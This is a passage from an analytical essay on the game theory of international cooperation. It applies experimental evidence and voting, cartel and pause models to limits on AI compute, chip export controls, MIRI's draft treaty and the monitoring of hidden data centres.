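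Despite the deterrent, coalition members broke their promises 31.6 per cent of the time. The coalition needed six members to form, and did so in 54 per cent of rounds. When members could not cheat but membership cost just as much, it formed in 62 per cent. The average number of contributions was 2.46 when members could cheat and 3.81 when they could not. Members who could cheat ended up with slightly less than the 8 experimental dollars they would have had without a coalition, whether or not they kept their promises.

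Members cheated in nearly a third of their decisions, even though the expected fine exceeded the gain from cheating by a fifth. A state with a discount factor of 0.9 in a coalition with a threshold of 0.899 would have a margin of only about 1 per cent, since it would give up 4.05 in future cooperation to save 4 today by cheating. Requiring all ten players to join raised contributions considerably because coalitions formed more often, but members cheated about as much as before.

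Outsiders may help to enforce an agreement. McEvoy (2012) let players pay to punish one another, and found that free riders outside a coalition were as likely as its members to punish a member who cheated. In models of trade penalties, by contrast, the coalition penalises the outsiders. Those models do not easily explain why people would pay to punish someone for free riding when they are free riding themselves.

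None of these experiments shows whether the prospect of losing future cooperation can hold a coalition together. Kosfeld's groups and the six-player groups met for a fixed 20 rounds, and their members could not cheat. Members of the ten-player groups could cheat, but those groups did not stay together.

### Losing a vote

The voting models make the more demanding prediction that states will stand aside, or even contribute, when a non-binding vote goes against them. The nearest evidence comes from public-goods games in which the players vote on how much everyone should give. Kroll, Cherry and Shogren reported in *Voting, Punishment, and Public Goods* (2007) that voting by itself did not increase cooperation, but that contributions rose significantly when players could punish those who ignored the result. That is roughly what Schneider and Slantchev would expect, since in their model a vote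 gets its force from the threat behind it.

People may also respect a rule more because they chose it. Two 2010 studies, one by Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman and the other by Sutter, Haigner and Kocher, found that people cooperated more under rules they had selected. Kingsley and Brown found no such effect in 2016.

In all these games, everyone gains if everyone contributes. A player who loses the vote may have to give more than they wanted, but the project itself doesn't harm them. In the running example, by contrast, an outvoted state loses 4 if the action goes ahead. The games leave out this loss, which accounts for nearly all of the state's temptation to break the rules.

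An early experiment by Palfrey and Rosenthal (1994) came closer to the model in another respect, because each player knew only their own cost of contributing to a public good. According to Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey, contributions were only slightly higher with a 90 per cent chance of another round than in a single round. The players did not vote, and nobody stood to lose from the public good.

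No published experiment appears to test Schneider and Slantchev's quotas directly, but the five-state example would be simple enough to try. In each round, five players would learn privately whether they were supporters or opponents, vote, and then decide what to spend. With an even chance of being a supporter and a quota of 3, opponents should stand aside if the chance of another round is 95 per cent and block the action if it is 80 per cent. If the chance of being a supporter were 80 per cent, supporters should start to hide their support at a quota of 3 but not at a quota of 4. This second test would be especially informative because supporters' honesty should not depend on the chance of another round. Subjects would need time to gain enough experience, since a game with a 95 per cent chance of continuing lasts 20 rounds on average, but experimenters have already run two-player games at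 that probability.

### Students and governments

Laboratory players risk very little. In the experiment with the inspector, breaking a promise cost a player an average of 0.8 experimental dollars, or 8 US cents. Some players may have cheated out of curiosity or because they had not calculated the loss. A government deciding whether to break an arms treaty would have far more to lose and a staff to work out the consequences, so the rate of cheating in the laboratory can't be used to estimate the rate among states.

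However, people respond strongly to δ only after they have played the same repeated game several times from the beginning. Governments negotiate constantly, but they seldom see a major agreement collapse and then start again under identical conditions. When they negotiate a new kind of restraint, they may resemble the beginners, whose cooperation rate rose only from 49 to 62 per cent as δ went from 0.105 to 0.895. But unlike the students in the inspection experiment, who could not talk at all, diplomats can talk at length before they commit themselves.

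Students can also behave differently from people with first-hand experience of the problem. In *The endogenous formation of common pool resource coalitions*, Chávez, Murphy and colleagues (2023) ran a shared-fishery game with both fishers and students. The fishers often paid for monitoring, which reduced poaching, and their coalitions generally raised members' earnings. The students formed fewer coalitions and rarely paid for monitoring, even when it would have been profitable. On average, members of the students' coalitions were no better off than they would have been with open access to the fishery.

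If officials resemble the fishers, experiments on students understate how strong coalitions would be in practice. But a fisher decides alone and lives with the result, while a government answers to voters and industries and may be out of office before the consequences arrive. Experimenters also set δ themselves by fixing the chance of another round, so their results can show how people respond to a given δ, but not what δ a government has.

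## Applying the conditions to limits on AI compute

A limit on AI compute would be a new kind of restraint for every government that accepted it. Compute is computing power or, more loosely, the chips, data centres and electricity that provide it. AI companies use it to train a model, which means adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model performs well, and then to run the model for users. A limit could cap the number of calculations used in one training run, the number of chips that anyone may link together, or both.

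Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, explain why governments might control compute rather than data, algorithms or trained models, which are easy to copy and share. Training an advanced model often takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of power, so the training is hard to hide. A government can keep chips from a buyer by blocking shipments. Inspectors can count chips and work out how much computing they can do. A few companies also dominate the hardest steps in making chips. In 2024, ASML, a Dutch company, made all the machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, made most of the advanced chips.

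Greenhouse gases are much harder to control in this way. No group of countries could stop another from burning its own coal, but a country that cannot buy advanced chips would need years to learn to make them.

These advantages may not last. Sastry and colleagues warn that better algorithms and hardware reduce the compute needed for a given result, and that some specialised models could be dangerous even if they use little compute. Controls also give their targets a reason to smuggle chips or build their own supply chain.

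### Fitting the model to chips and states

Nobody seems to have applied Schneider and Slantchev's quota conditions to compute, so the only published source for the mapping below is their model. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) is the closest work and studies a pause in AI development between two countries. Gan's model has no voting rule, and both countries gain from the pause, so it leaves out states that would rather prevent one.

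| Symbol | In the voting model | For a compute limit |
|---|---|---|
| N | The number of states | States that could train an advanced model or hold up the supply of chips |
| 1 unit | What each state can spend per period | Money, diplomatic influence, and control over chips or the equipment that makes them |
| θ | The lead in spending that the action requires | The effort needed to find chips, inspect data centres and keep the limit in force |
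| a | A supporter's gain or an opponent's loss | Lower risk of a disaster, or lost growth and military advantage |
| p | The chance that a state is a supporter | The chance that a government wants the limit when a decision comes up |
| δ | The weight on the next period | Patience, multiplied by the chance that the limit will still matter |

How many states belong in N depends on how long the limit has to last. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives rough estimates of how soon other developers would catch up. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together but did not enforce the limit elsewhere, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. N for a short pause therefore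 includes those two states and perhaps the few others that control a step in making chips, while for a pause of decades it includes nearly every state.

The value of a is harder to estimate because even its sign depends on what a government believes. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has long warned about superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every mental task. They report that many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10 per cent. A government that shares this fear gains from a limit, while one that expects to win a race safely loses from it.

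### Where the assumptions fail

The model assumes that every state has the same resources, which is plainly wrong for compute. Suppose the five states of the running example still own 5 units between them, but one owns 2 and the other four own 0.75 each. If a small state is the only opponent, the supporters have 4.25 units and need 3.75 to be sure of a lead of 3. If the large state is the only opponent, they have 3 units and need 5. The supporters can win only the first contest, even though both votes are four to one. Schneider and Slantchev suggest that unequal resources would call for other rules, such as weighted votes. For compute, the weights would have to give the United States and China something close to a veto.

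The model also draws each state's preferences anew each period. Schneider and Slantchev note that this does not suit a single-issue organisation, whose members "vote once, pay every period". A cap on compute looks like a single issue, but a treaty would soon create smaller decisions, such as whether to inspect a suspicious site, approve a particular training run or admit a new member. A government could easily win some of these votes and lose others, so the quota conditions suit decisions made under a compute treaty better than the decision to adopt one.

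States' preferences may also be linked. A serious accident could lead many governments to support limits at once, and Schneider and Slantchev expect that a link affecting all states alike would change their results little. But a freeze on AI development may favour whichever country is ahead. If so, the leader's support makes the follower's less likely, and their expectation does not cover that kind of link.

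Governments can see each other's votes, payments and export rules, but not what the chips in a foreign data centre are calculating. The assumption that states can observe each other's contributions therefore fails without inspections.

A limit meant to prevent superintelligence can also tolerate few holdouts. Scher and colleagues point out that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, yet India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining it and North Korea did so after leaving. They consider a single superintelligence as dangerous as a large nuclear war, so the same record under an AI limit would count as failure. The problem is therefore closer to Maggi and Morelli's model, in which one state can defeat the collective action by staying out. A limit meant only to slow development could survive a few small violators, as the whaling moratorium has.

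### Opponents that never change sides

Suppose a state opposes the limit in every period, and the limit is in force whenever nobody blocks it. If the state doesn't block it, it gets 1 − a per period, even if it contributes nothing. If it does, it gets very nearly 1 now and 1 in each later period, after cooperation has collapsed, so blocking is better at every discount factor.

The opponent's average gain from cooperation, ζ, is −a, so no value of δ satisfies the condition for standing aside in a coalition of the willing. The supporters have to pay the opponent, penalise it or outspend it.

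Outspending requires only the supporters' cooperation. The conditions below are based on the reasoning behind Schneider and Slantchev's no-blocking contribution, the advance payment that lets an agent overcome any resistance. The conditions themselves are not in their article.

Let S permanent supporters face N − S permanent opponents, each with 1 unit to spend. The supporters are sure to succeed if they would still have a lead of θ after every opponent had spent everything. If each supporter spends x, this means

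Sx − (N − S) = θ, or x = (θ + N − S)/S.

No supporter can spend more than 1 unit, so x can be at most 1, which requires

S ≥ (N + θ)/2.

The opponents can see that resistance is useless and spend nothing. The supporters have then spent N − S more than the limit costs, which is at least 1 unit if there is any opponent at all. One supporter could therefore keep its x, and the limit would still hold that period. Suppose the supporters respond to this by giving up the limit for good. A supporter that pays gets 1 − x + a in every period, while one that cheats gets 1 + a once and 1 thereafter. Paying is at least as good when

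1 − x + a ≥ (1 − δ)(1 + a) + δ, or δ ≥ x/a.

In the five-state example, with θ = 3 and a = 4, at least four states must be supporters. Each spends (3 + 1)/4 = 1, its whole unit, and the threshold discount factor is 0.25. For Schneider and Slantchev's 20 states, with θ = 11 and a = 3, the formulas give:

| Supporters | Permanent opponents | Each supporter spends | Threshold discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
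| 15 or fewer | 5 or more | Not enough resources | none works |
| 16 | 4 | 0.94 | 0.31 |
| 17 | 3 | 0.82 | 0.27 |
| 18 | 2 | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| 19 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.55 | none needed |

These thresholds are far below the 0.899 that the five states needed for a coalition of the willing at p = 0.5. An opponent there had to give up 4 for a modest future gain, whereas a supporter that breaches the limit here saves only x and loses a − x in every later period. Since x is at most 1 and a is assumed to be at least 2, the threshold cannot exceed 1/2. The punishment also does not have to be permanent. In the five-state example, suspending the limit for one period after a breach is enough if δ is at least 1/3.

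The difficulty is getting enough supporters. With 20 states, the limit raises total welfare once 12 support it, but imposing it takes 16. The supporters' safety margin also covers only resistance by every opponent or one missing contribution, not both together. In the small example, the limit would fail if one of the four supporters kept its unit while the opponent spent a hundredth of its own.

Paying and penalising have different costs. For four supporters and one permanent opponent, the three responses compare as follows:

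| Response | Cost to each supporter per period | Opponent's payoff per period | What it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.75 for the limit, 1 to the opponent | 1 | Wealth beyond the supporters' single units |
| Penalise | 0.75, plus the cost of keeping the threat credible | −3 | A penalty in the next period worth at least 4/δ to the opponent |
| Outspend | 1 | −3 | At least four supporters |

Outspending costs the supporters less than paying, but it leaves the opponent much worse off. The penalty would have to be at least 4.44 at δ = 0.9 and 8 at δ = 0.5, so a patient opponent is easier to deter this way than an impatient one.

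With three supporters and two permanent opponents, outspending would take 5 units and the supporters have only 3, so they would have to pay or penalise the opponents. Payment looks barely possible on paper, because the supporters gain 12 in total, the limit costs 3, and the opponents would need 8 of the remaining 9. But most of what a supporter gains from a compute limit is a lower risk of disaster, which it cannot transfer, so the money would have to come from somewhere else.

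### Export controls on chips

Export controls on advanced chips are the nearest thing to a working coalition of the willing. The United States has restricted their sale to China since 2022. Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies make chipmaking equipment, adopted their own controls in 2023. Controls cost the countries that impose them, because their companies lose sales.

A concentrated supply chain makes free riding less tempting than the model suggests. A supporter free rides when it expects enough others to act without it. A country whose companies control an indispensable step can't rely on others in this way, because it knows the controls will fail if it stays out. This does not apply to countries that only host data centres, since a buyer who cannot rent chips in one of them can try another.

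Washington tried to close that gap on 16 November 2026. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that a new rule requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, in order to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in data centres there. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, so data-centre operators from other countries will probably bear much of the burden.

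China's response resembles that of an opponent that contributes nothing and spends resources to resist. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington went ahead. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, China's suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium, antimony and other critical minerals to the United States was also due to expire later that month. Controls can also provoke slower resistance. If China learns to make equivalent chips at home, it gains resources to resist, and the supporters have to spend more to stay ahead.

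The United States has not been entirely consistent either. HeadTopics reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that the Commerce Department was slow to restrict certain Nvidia chips, and that President Trump suggested the United States might sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. A state under restrictions has less reason to give in if it expects them to be relaxed.

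American export controls restrict other countries' access to chips but do not cap what American companies may train. They therefore protect America's lead rather than create a collective restraint, and China would be foolish to treat them as an offer of one. They matter to a future agreement mainly because they show that governments can withhold chips, and at what cost.

### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher and colleagues' draft would bind the countries that lead it as well as everyone else. Its limits depend on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run.

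| Operations in the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The draft prohibits training existing models further with more than 10²³ operations, though people could keep using them. The upper limit is low, given that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

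The draft would also bar anyone from keeping a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can carry out 989 trillion operations a second in the draft's standard number format. At half that speed, 16 of them would need about four years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴ operations, but only about two weeks to reach the lower threshold of 10²². Inspectors could therefore miss a run slightly above the lower threshold, but they would have years to discover one large enough to break the upper limit.

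The United States and China would form an executive council that acts only by consensus, and each could veto the decisions of the technical body under it. Other powerful states might join the council later. States outside the council would have to comply, as members of a universal organisation do, but would have no vote on it.

Consensus protects both leaders from being outvoted, but it could let the limit become less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of capability to about a third each year. If that continued, in two years a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 9 × 10²⁴ today. Lowering the limit to compensate would need both governments' agreement, so a government that preferred a looser limit could get one by doing nothing. This is the reverse of the whaling moratorium, where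 inaction preserves the restraint. The draft therefore prohibits research that would make frontier training more efficient. Scher and colleagues think governments could enforce this through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

For countries that would rather not join, the draft relies on all three responses to a permanent opponent. As an incentive to join, members would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Non-members would lose access to AI chips and the equipment used to make them, and could face sanctions. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, members could go beyond sanctions and disrupt the project.

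Withholding chips restrains a country even if it never agrees to join the coalition, because it cannot train a large model without them. The tariffs that Nordhaus proposes for a climate club lack this advantage, since a country can pay them and go on emitting. Withholding chips works less well against a country that already has a large stock of them or can make its own, and it cannot bring in either of the two states on the council.

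Scher and colleagues accept that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in mid-2025 to sign, but they argue that leaders who understood the danger would act, and that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction should be enough to persuade them. They propose starting with less demanding steps, such as transparency and confidence-building, and tightening the terms as political support grows. They expect both governments to become supporters, and offer no way to restrain either against its will.

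Fear of disaster may not be enough to keep a government in the agreement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) addresses the objection that AI agreements are unstable because a state can gain by defecting and restarting the race. In its two-sided model, cooperation preserves the current balance of power, while a race carries a risk of catastrophe for both sides. The most stable agreement gives a defector the smallest increase in its chance of winning.

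Whether a government would defect depends heavily on how much worse it considers catastrophe than losing the race. Suppose, for illustration, that winning is worth 1, losing 0 and preserving the balance 1/2, and that the race has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. A government that regards catastrophe as no worse than losing will defect whenever its chance of winning an otherwise safe race exceeds 56 per cent, so a small head start would be enough. If it values catastrophe at −4, defecting would leave it no better off than keeping the agreement, even if it were certain to win whenever catastrophe was avoided. Scher and colleagues' argument from a 10 per cent risk therefore works only for governments that believe that estimate and see extinction as far worse than defeat.

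Another objection is that the surveillance the treaty needs, which includes tracking researchers and concentrating chips in monitored sites, could help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues reply that without a treaty, one to ten people could end up controlling superintelligence, which would concentrate power far more. This reply will persuade only people who already think superintelligence is a real prospect.

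### Handing over chips in advance

Delegation may suit limits on AI compute because states can hand over chips. It seemed unsuitable for restraints in general because a state cannot hand over a promise not to do something. Sastry and colleagues discuss measures including multiparty control, under which no party could start a risky training run alone, and a joint AI "megaproject" in which countries collaborate.

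An agency that held the chips would resemble Schneider and Slantchev's agent. States would give it chips before knowing which training runs they would want, and it would release computing time only after a successful vote. In the running example, each state had to give the agent 0.75 of its unit so that opponents could not resist with what remained. A compute agency would likewise need most of each state's chips, and it would have to keep collecting as states acquired more. If a state handed over three-quarters of its stock and then bought as many new chips as it had owned at the start, it would have more chips outside the agency than inside.

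The agency would also have to house the chips in some country, which could seize them, whereas the agent in the model cannot take the states' money for itself. Spreading the data centres across several countries would reduce what any one host could take. Hardware that needed several countries' approval to run would help more, if it could withstand tampering by someone with physical access to it.

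A government that already knows it wants to race ahead would keep its chips, just as a permanent opponent would refuse to pay the agent. Scher and colleagues object to joint development because they think nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe, so an international project could end the race and still build something catastrophic.

### Where governments stood in November 2026

The United States and China were discussing AI risks in late 2026 but had not announced any shared limit on compute. After President Xi visited Washington in September, the White House said the two countries had set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term for AI. China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel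 for communicating about AI incidents.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The incident channel would let each government alert the other. These steps could make it easier to negotiate a limit later, and they resemble the confidence-building stage that Scher and colleagues propose. Each side gives up little by taking them, so agreeing to them reveals little about whether either would accept a restraint that required a large sacrifice.

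Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington announced its new chip rule. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent, the two leaders agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. Bessent also said the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough.

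EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation that he said could constrain AI, while Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety. In the model's terms, the American government was an opponent of a global compute limit. China's position is less clear, because a government can favour coordination on safety without wanting a cap on its own training runs, especially while it is trying to catch up. No group of other states has the resources to outspend the United States, so a limit would have to wait until the American government changed its position.

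That could happen, since American policy on AI may change with the president or after a serious accident. But the possibility of such changes also makes any bargain between the two leaders fragile. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump's term ends in January 2029. If both governments expected their cooperation to end then, each would have a reason to abandon it sooner. A restraint meant to last for decades would therefore need support from people who expect to govern after Trump.

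## Secret use of compute and how long an agreement can last

Governments that agree to limit AI compute also have to find out whether the others are keeping the limit. A secret training programme could stay hidden for much longer than the single period the voting models allow, and its owner would benefit throughout.

### When discovery comes late

Suppose cheating gains a state g a year until the others discover it after T years, and the end of cooperation then costs it s a year for ever. If the state discounts the future continuously at an annual rate of r, the gain is worth g(1 − e^(−rT))/r today and the later loss is worth s × e^(−rT)/r. Cheating does not pay if

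e^(−rT) ≥ g/(g + s).

This is the threshold for the emissions cap again, with the left side as the discount factor over the whole delay.

With g = 1 and s = 0.5, the left side must be at least 2/3. The delays below are calculated for those values and are not estimates for any real agreement.

| Annual discount rate | Longest delay that still deters cheating |
|---|---|
| 5% | 8.1 years |
| 10% | 4.1 years |
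| 20% | 2.0 years |
| 35% | 1.2 years |

A rate of 35 per cent could combine 5 per cent for patience with a 30 per cent annual rate at which the agreement becomes irrelevant. Harsher punishment only partly offsets such a high rate. At 35 per cent, doubling s to 1 extends the longest delay from 1.2 to 2.0 years, and a three-year delay would require an s of 1.86.

If discovery is equally likely at any moment, the average delay before discovery can be a little longer: 10 years at a discount rate of 5 per cent and 1.4 years at 35 per cent. Being discovered a year earlier than average hurts the violator more than being discovered a year later helps it, because the violator discounts later years more heavily.

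The formula assumes that the other states can still punish the violator when they discover the secret programme. They may not be able to if the programme has already given the violator a decisive advantage. Where that is a risk, they have to discover the programme before it succeeds, however patient the violator is.

### Punishing states that have not cheated

Governments could catch cheats sooner by acting on weaker evidence, but they would then sometimes punish a state that had kept the agreement. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, study this problem in a cartel whose firms agree to restrict output to keep prices high. Each firm sees only the market price, not how much the others produce, and the price falls both when another firm secretly produces more and when demand is weak. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. If the market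 price drops below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time and then resume the cartel.

In this equilibrium no firm cheats, and every firm knows that a low price reflects weak demand. They still have to carry out the punishment, because if they ignored low prices, each firm would gain by producing more. In one example, the price falls below the trigger in 2.5 per cent of the weeks when the cartel is operating, and each punishment lasts ten weeks. The cartel therefore breaks down about once a year and spends a fifth of its time in punishments that no firm provoked. Green and Porter chose these figures to resemble Porter's estimates for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s.

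False alarms would reduce what two states gain from the emissions cap with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Say neither state can see the other's emissions, but a shared alarm goes off in half the years when one of them cheats and in a tenth of the years when neither does. If an alarm ends the cap for good, the threshold discount factor rises from 0.5 to 0.77. At δ = 0.9 the cap can still hold, but a false alarm ends it after ten years on average, and the states keep only 53 per cent of the gain from a cap without false alarms. If they instead suspend the cap for five years after each alarm, they keep 73 per cent. A four-year suspension would be too short to deter cheating.

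Grim trigger is therefore a poor punishment when evidence is uncertain. States could investigate an alarm before responding, but this would take time, and a real violator would keep advancing during the investigation.

### A game with a response window

In Gan's model of a pause in AI development, time is the main constraint. The model has two countries, a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, Gan's term for picking up the leader's methods. In the main example, diffusion initially accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's progress. If the leader stopped, diffusion would fade as the gap closed, so the follower would need 12 months to catch up rather than six.

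Under the agreement, both countries stop work on making their AI more capable but continue safety research. If one secretly resumes, the other has to find out and restart its own programme before it loses its strategic position. Gan calls the time available the response window. If the follower secretly advances, the window is the time it needs to catch up, minus any time the leader needs to restart.

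The game covers one round of decisions at a review date:

1. The leader proposes a level of monitoring. If the follower refuses, the two countries race.
2. If the follower accepts, each country pays for the monitoring, and then each decides whether to pause or secretly advance.
3. If only one country advances, monitoring may reveal it within the response window. The other country then chooses between restarting and waiting.

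Before the cost of monitoring, the payoffs to the leader and the follower are:

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| Leader advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

These numbers assume that survival is worth 1 to each country and that control over the technology is worth another 4, which they share equally unless one breaks out alone and takes all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Advancing reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. A mutual pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and a successful breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 to the country that advances.

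The game is a prisoners' dilemma, so without monitoring both countries would advance. Monitoring can deter them only if a country that discovers a breach would restart. The threat is credible here because the country gets 1.0 from restarting and 0.6 from waiting. Restarting recovers a share of control worth 1.2, but the country spends 0.6 more on development and loses 0.2 because a race makes survival less likely.

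### How much monitoring is enough, and how much is too much

Let m be the rate at which monitoring would uncover a secret advance, in findings per month, and let w be the response window in months. The chance of a finding in time is 1 − e^(−mw). A cheat gets 1.0 if the finding comes in time and 3.2 if it does not. Each country therefore prefers to keep the pause when

3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5, or mw ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383.

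This sets the minimum monitoring that deters cheating. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and a mutual pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will accept an m above 1.5/27 = 0.0556. Gan's Proposition 4 states that an agreement can hold if and only if the minimum needed to deter cheating is no greater than this maximum for both countries. With these payoffs, the response window must be at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months. Racing remains an equilibrium even then, so the result shows only that cooperation is possible.

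With a window of 12 months, monitoring has to uncover only 32 per cent of secret advances in time to make cheating unattractive on average. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Cutting that chance to 10 per cent would require an m of 0.19, which would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperating. The agreement therefore relies on both governments calculating correctly, which many players failed to do in the laboratory when an inspector could fine them.

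### Why the window shrinks

During the pause, the follower stays the same distance behind. But both countries keep adding chips, and Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later in the pause therefore has more compute and catches up faster.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Least monitoring that deters | Payoff after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
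| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.491 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

A race is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. Cooperation can hold only until month 18.9, when the window reaches the critical length of 6.89 months.

If monitoring cost half as much, a window of 3.45 months would be enough, and cooperation could hold through month 31.8. After that, the game no longer applies, because the proposed pause would end as scheduled at month 36, before a secret programme could catch up. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would need a window of 13.79 months, which is longer than they have even at the start, so no agreement could hold. A slow response would also shorten the agreement, with cooperation lasting only until month 10.9 if the leader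 needed two months to restart.

The gap in capability is therefore a poor guide to how long an agreement can last. In the model, the window shrinks only because compute keeps growing. If a treaty also stopped both countries from adding chips, a secret programme that started late in the pause would have no more compute than one that started early. So limits on chip production could lengthen a pause even if inspectors got no better at finding violations.

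### Near-equal rivals and safer pauses

Gan's example suits an agreement between a clear leader and a follower that depends on it. The dates change a great deal under other assumptions:

| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Follower six months behind, with as much compute as the leader | Never |
| Equal capability and compute, with a six-month lead decisive | Never |
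| Equal capability and compute, with a 12-month lead decisive | 12.4 |
| Leader would get 55% of the control after a race | 10.8 |
| Both countries do equal safety research | 25.5 |

A follower with as much compute as the leader relies on its own research, which does not fade as the gap closes. It would catch up in 4.4 months rather than 12, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, the two countries could begin an agreement, but by Gan's formula it could hold for only about five months.

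If two countries are equally capable, a secret advance immediately puts one of them ahead. If any lead is decisive, no amount of monitoring can deter such an advance. The result therefore depends on how large a lead a country would need to take control, which the model cannot determine.

Unequal prospects also make agreement harder. If the leader expects to have 55 per cent of the control after a race, the follower has less to gain from a mutual pause and more to gain from a breakout. The follower's temptation to cheat then determines how long the agreement can last.

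An agreement could last longer if it also required the follower to match the leader's safety research. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, the chance of catastrophe is 2.3 per cent without this requirement and 1.6 per cent with it, a cut of about a third. Applying the same cut to the 10 per cent risk in the payoffs raises the value of a mutual pause to about 2.6 and lowers the critical window to 5.44 months. The requirement is worth including as long as checking it raises the unit cost of monitoring by no more than 27 per cent.

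The payoffs are based on a 40 per cent risk from a race, half the 80 per cent in the scenario behind Gan's simulations. At 80 per cent, a race would be worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 = −0.2, so a country that discovered a breach would rather wait. Its threat to restart would not be credible, and monitoring would deter nobody. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. Something else would have to hold the agreement together until then, after which cooperation can last until month 10.4.

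A lower risk from AI would not solve the problem either. If developing AI at full speed carried a 25 per cent risk rather than 75 per cent, a race between the two countries would carry a 28 per cent risk. The threat to restart development would be credible from the start, but the countries would gain so little from a pause that, at the original monitoring cost, it could hold only through month 0.1. Barrett found a similar tension in climate treaties, where the states that gain most from cooperation are the least able to threaten to suspend it.

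### What the dates can and cannot show

Gan calls the payoffs, monitoring costs and risks illustrative, so the dates depend on chosen inputs and are not forecasts of how long a treaty between the United States and China would last. Gan presents the model as a test for proposals such as the AI Futures Project's Plan A, under which the two countries would pause from 2035 to 2040. Whether a proposal passed would depend on numbers that nobody has yet measured.

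The game is also finite. A country that starts to advance cannot stop and hide its programme again, and a successful breakout ends the game. Its rival has no later chance to punish it, so a finding is useful only if it arrives within the window. Unlike in the voting models, the threat of ending future cooperation plays no part.

It is uncertain whether a breakout would be final. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes a leader that waits the full 36 months. But the leader then restarts and still reaches the most advanced level of AI first, in month 39.6. If only finishing first mattered, the follower's breakout would not be decisive in this example. The game therefore assumes that a country could use a temporary lead to gain something lasting.

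The model does not solve the case where governments renew the agreement repeatedly. Gan expects that renewal could help, because each country would then have future cooperation to lose. But the shrinking window may limit this benefit. If both governments can calculate that cooperation will fail around month 19, every earlier renewal is weaker, as it would be with a known expiry date. Agreements whose terms lengthen the window over time would avoid this problem.

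Gan also assumes that every finding of a violation is true. If monitoring sometimes produced a false finding against a compliant country, a restart could begin a race that neither country wanted. Unlike a price war in a cartel, that race might not end after ten weeks.

### Finding chips and data centres

The monitoring rate in Gan's model represents real monitoring methods, most of which are still unproven. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides monitoring into three tasks: watching the chips in declared data centres, tracking new chips as factories make them, and finding chips that a government has hidden.

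They expect the first two tasks to be technically feasible. Inspectors could stay in declared data centres, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the reported work. If the inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator could switch the chips off. New chips are also easy to track because their production depends on ASML and TSMC, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that advanced AI chips need. If tracking failed, governments could stop production at a handful of factories.

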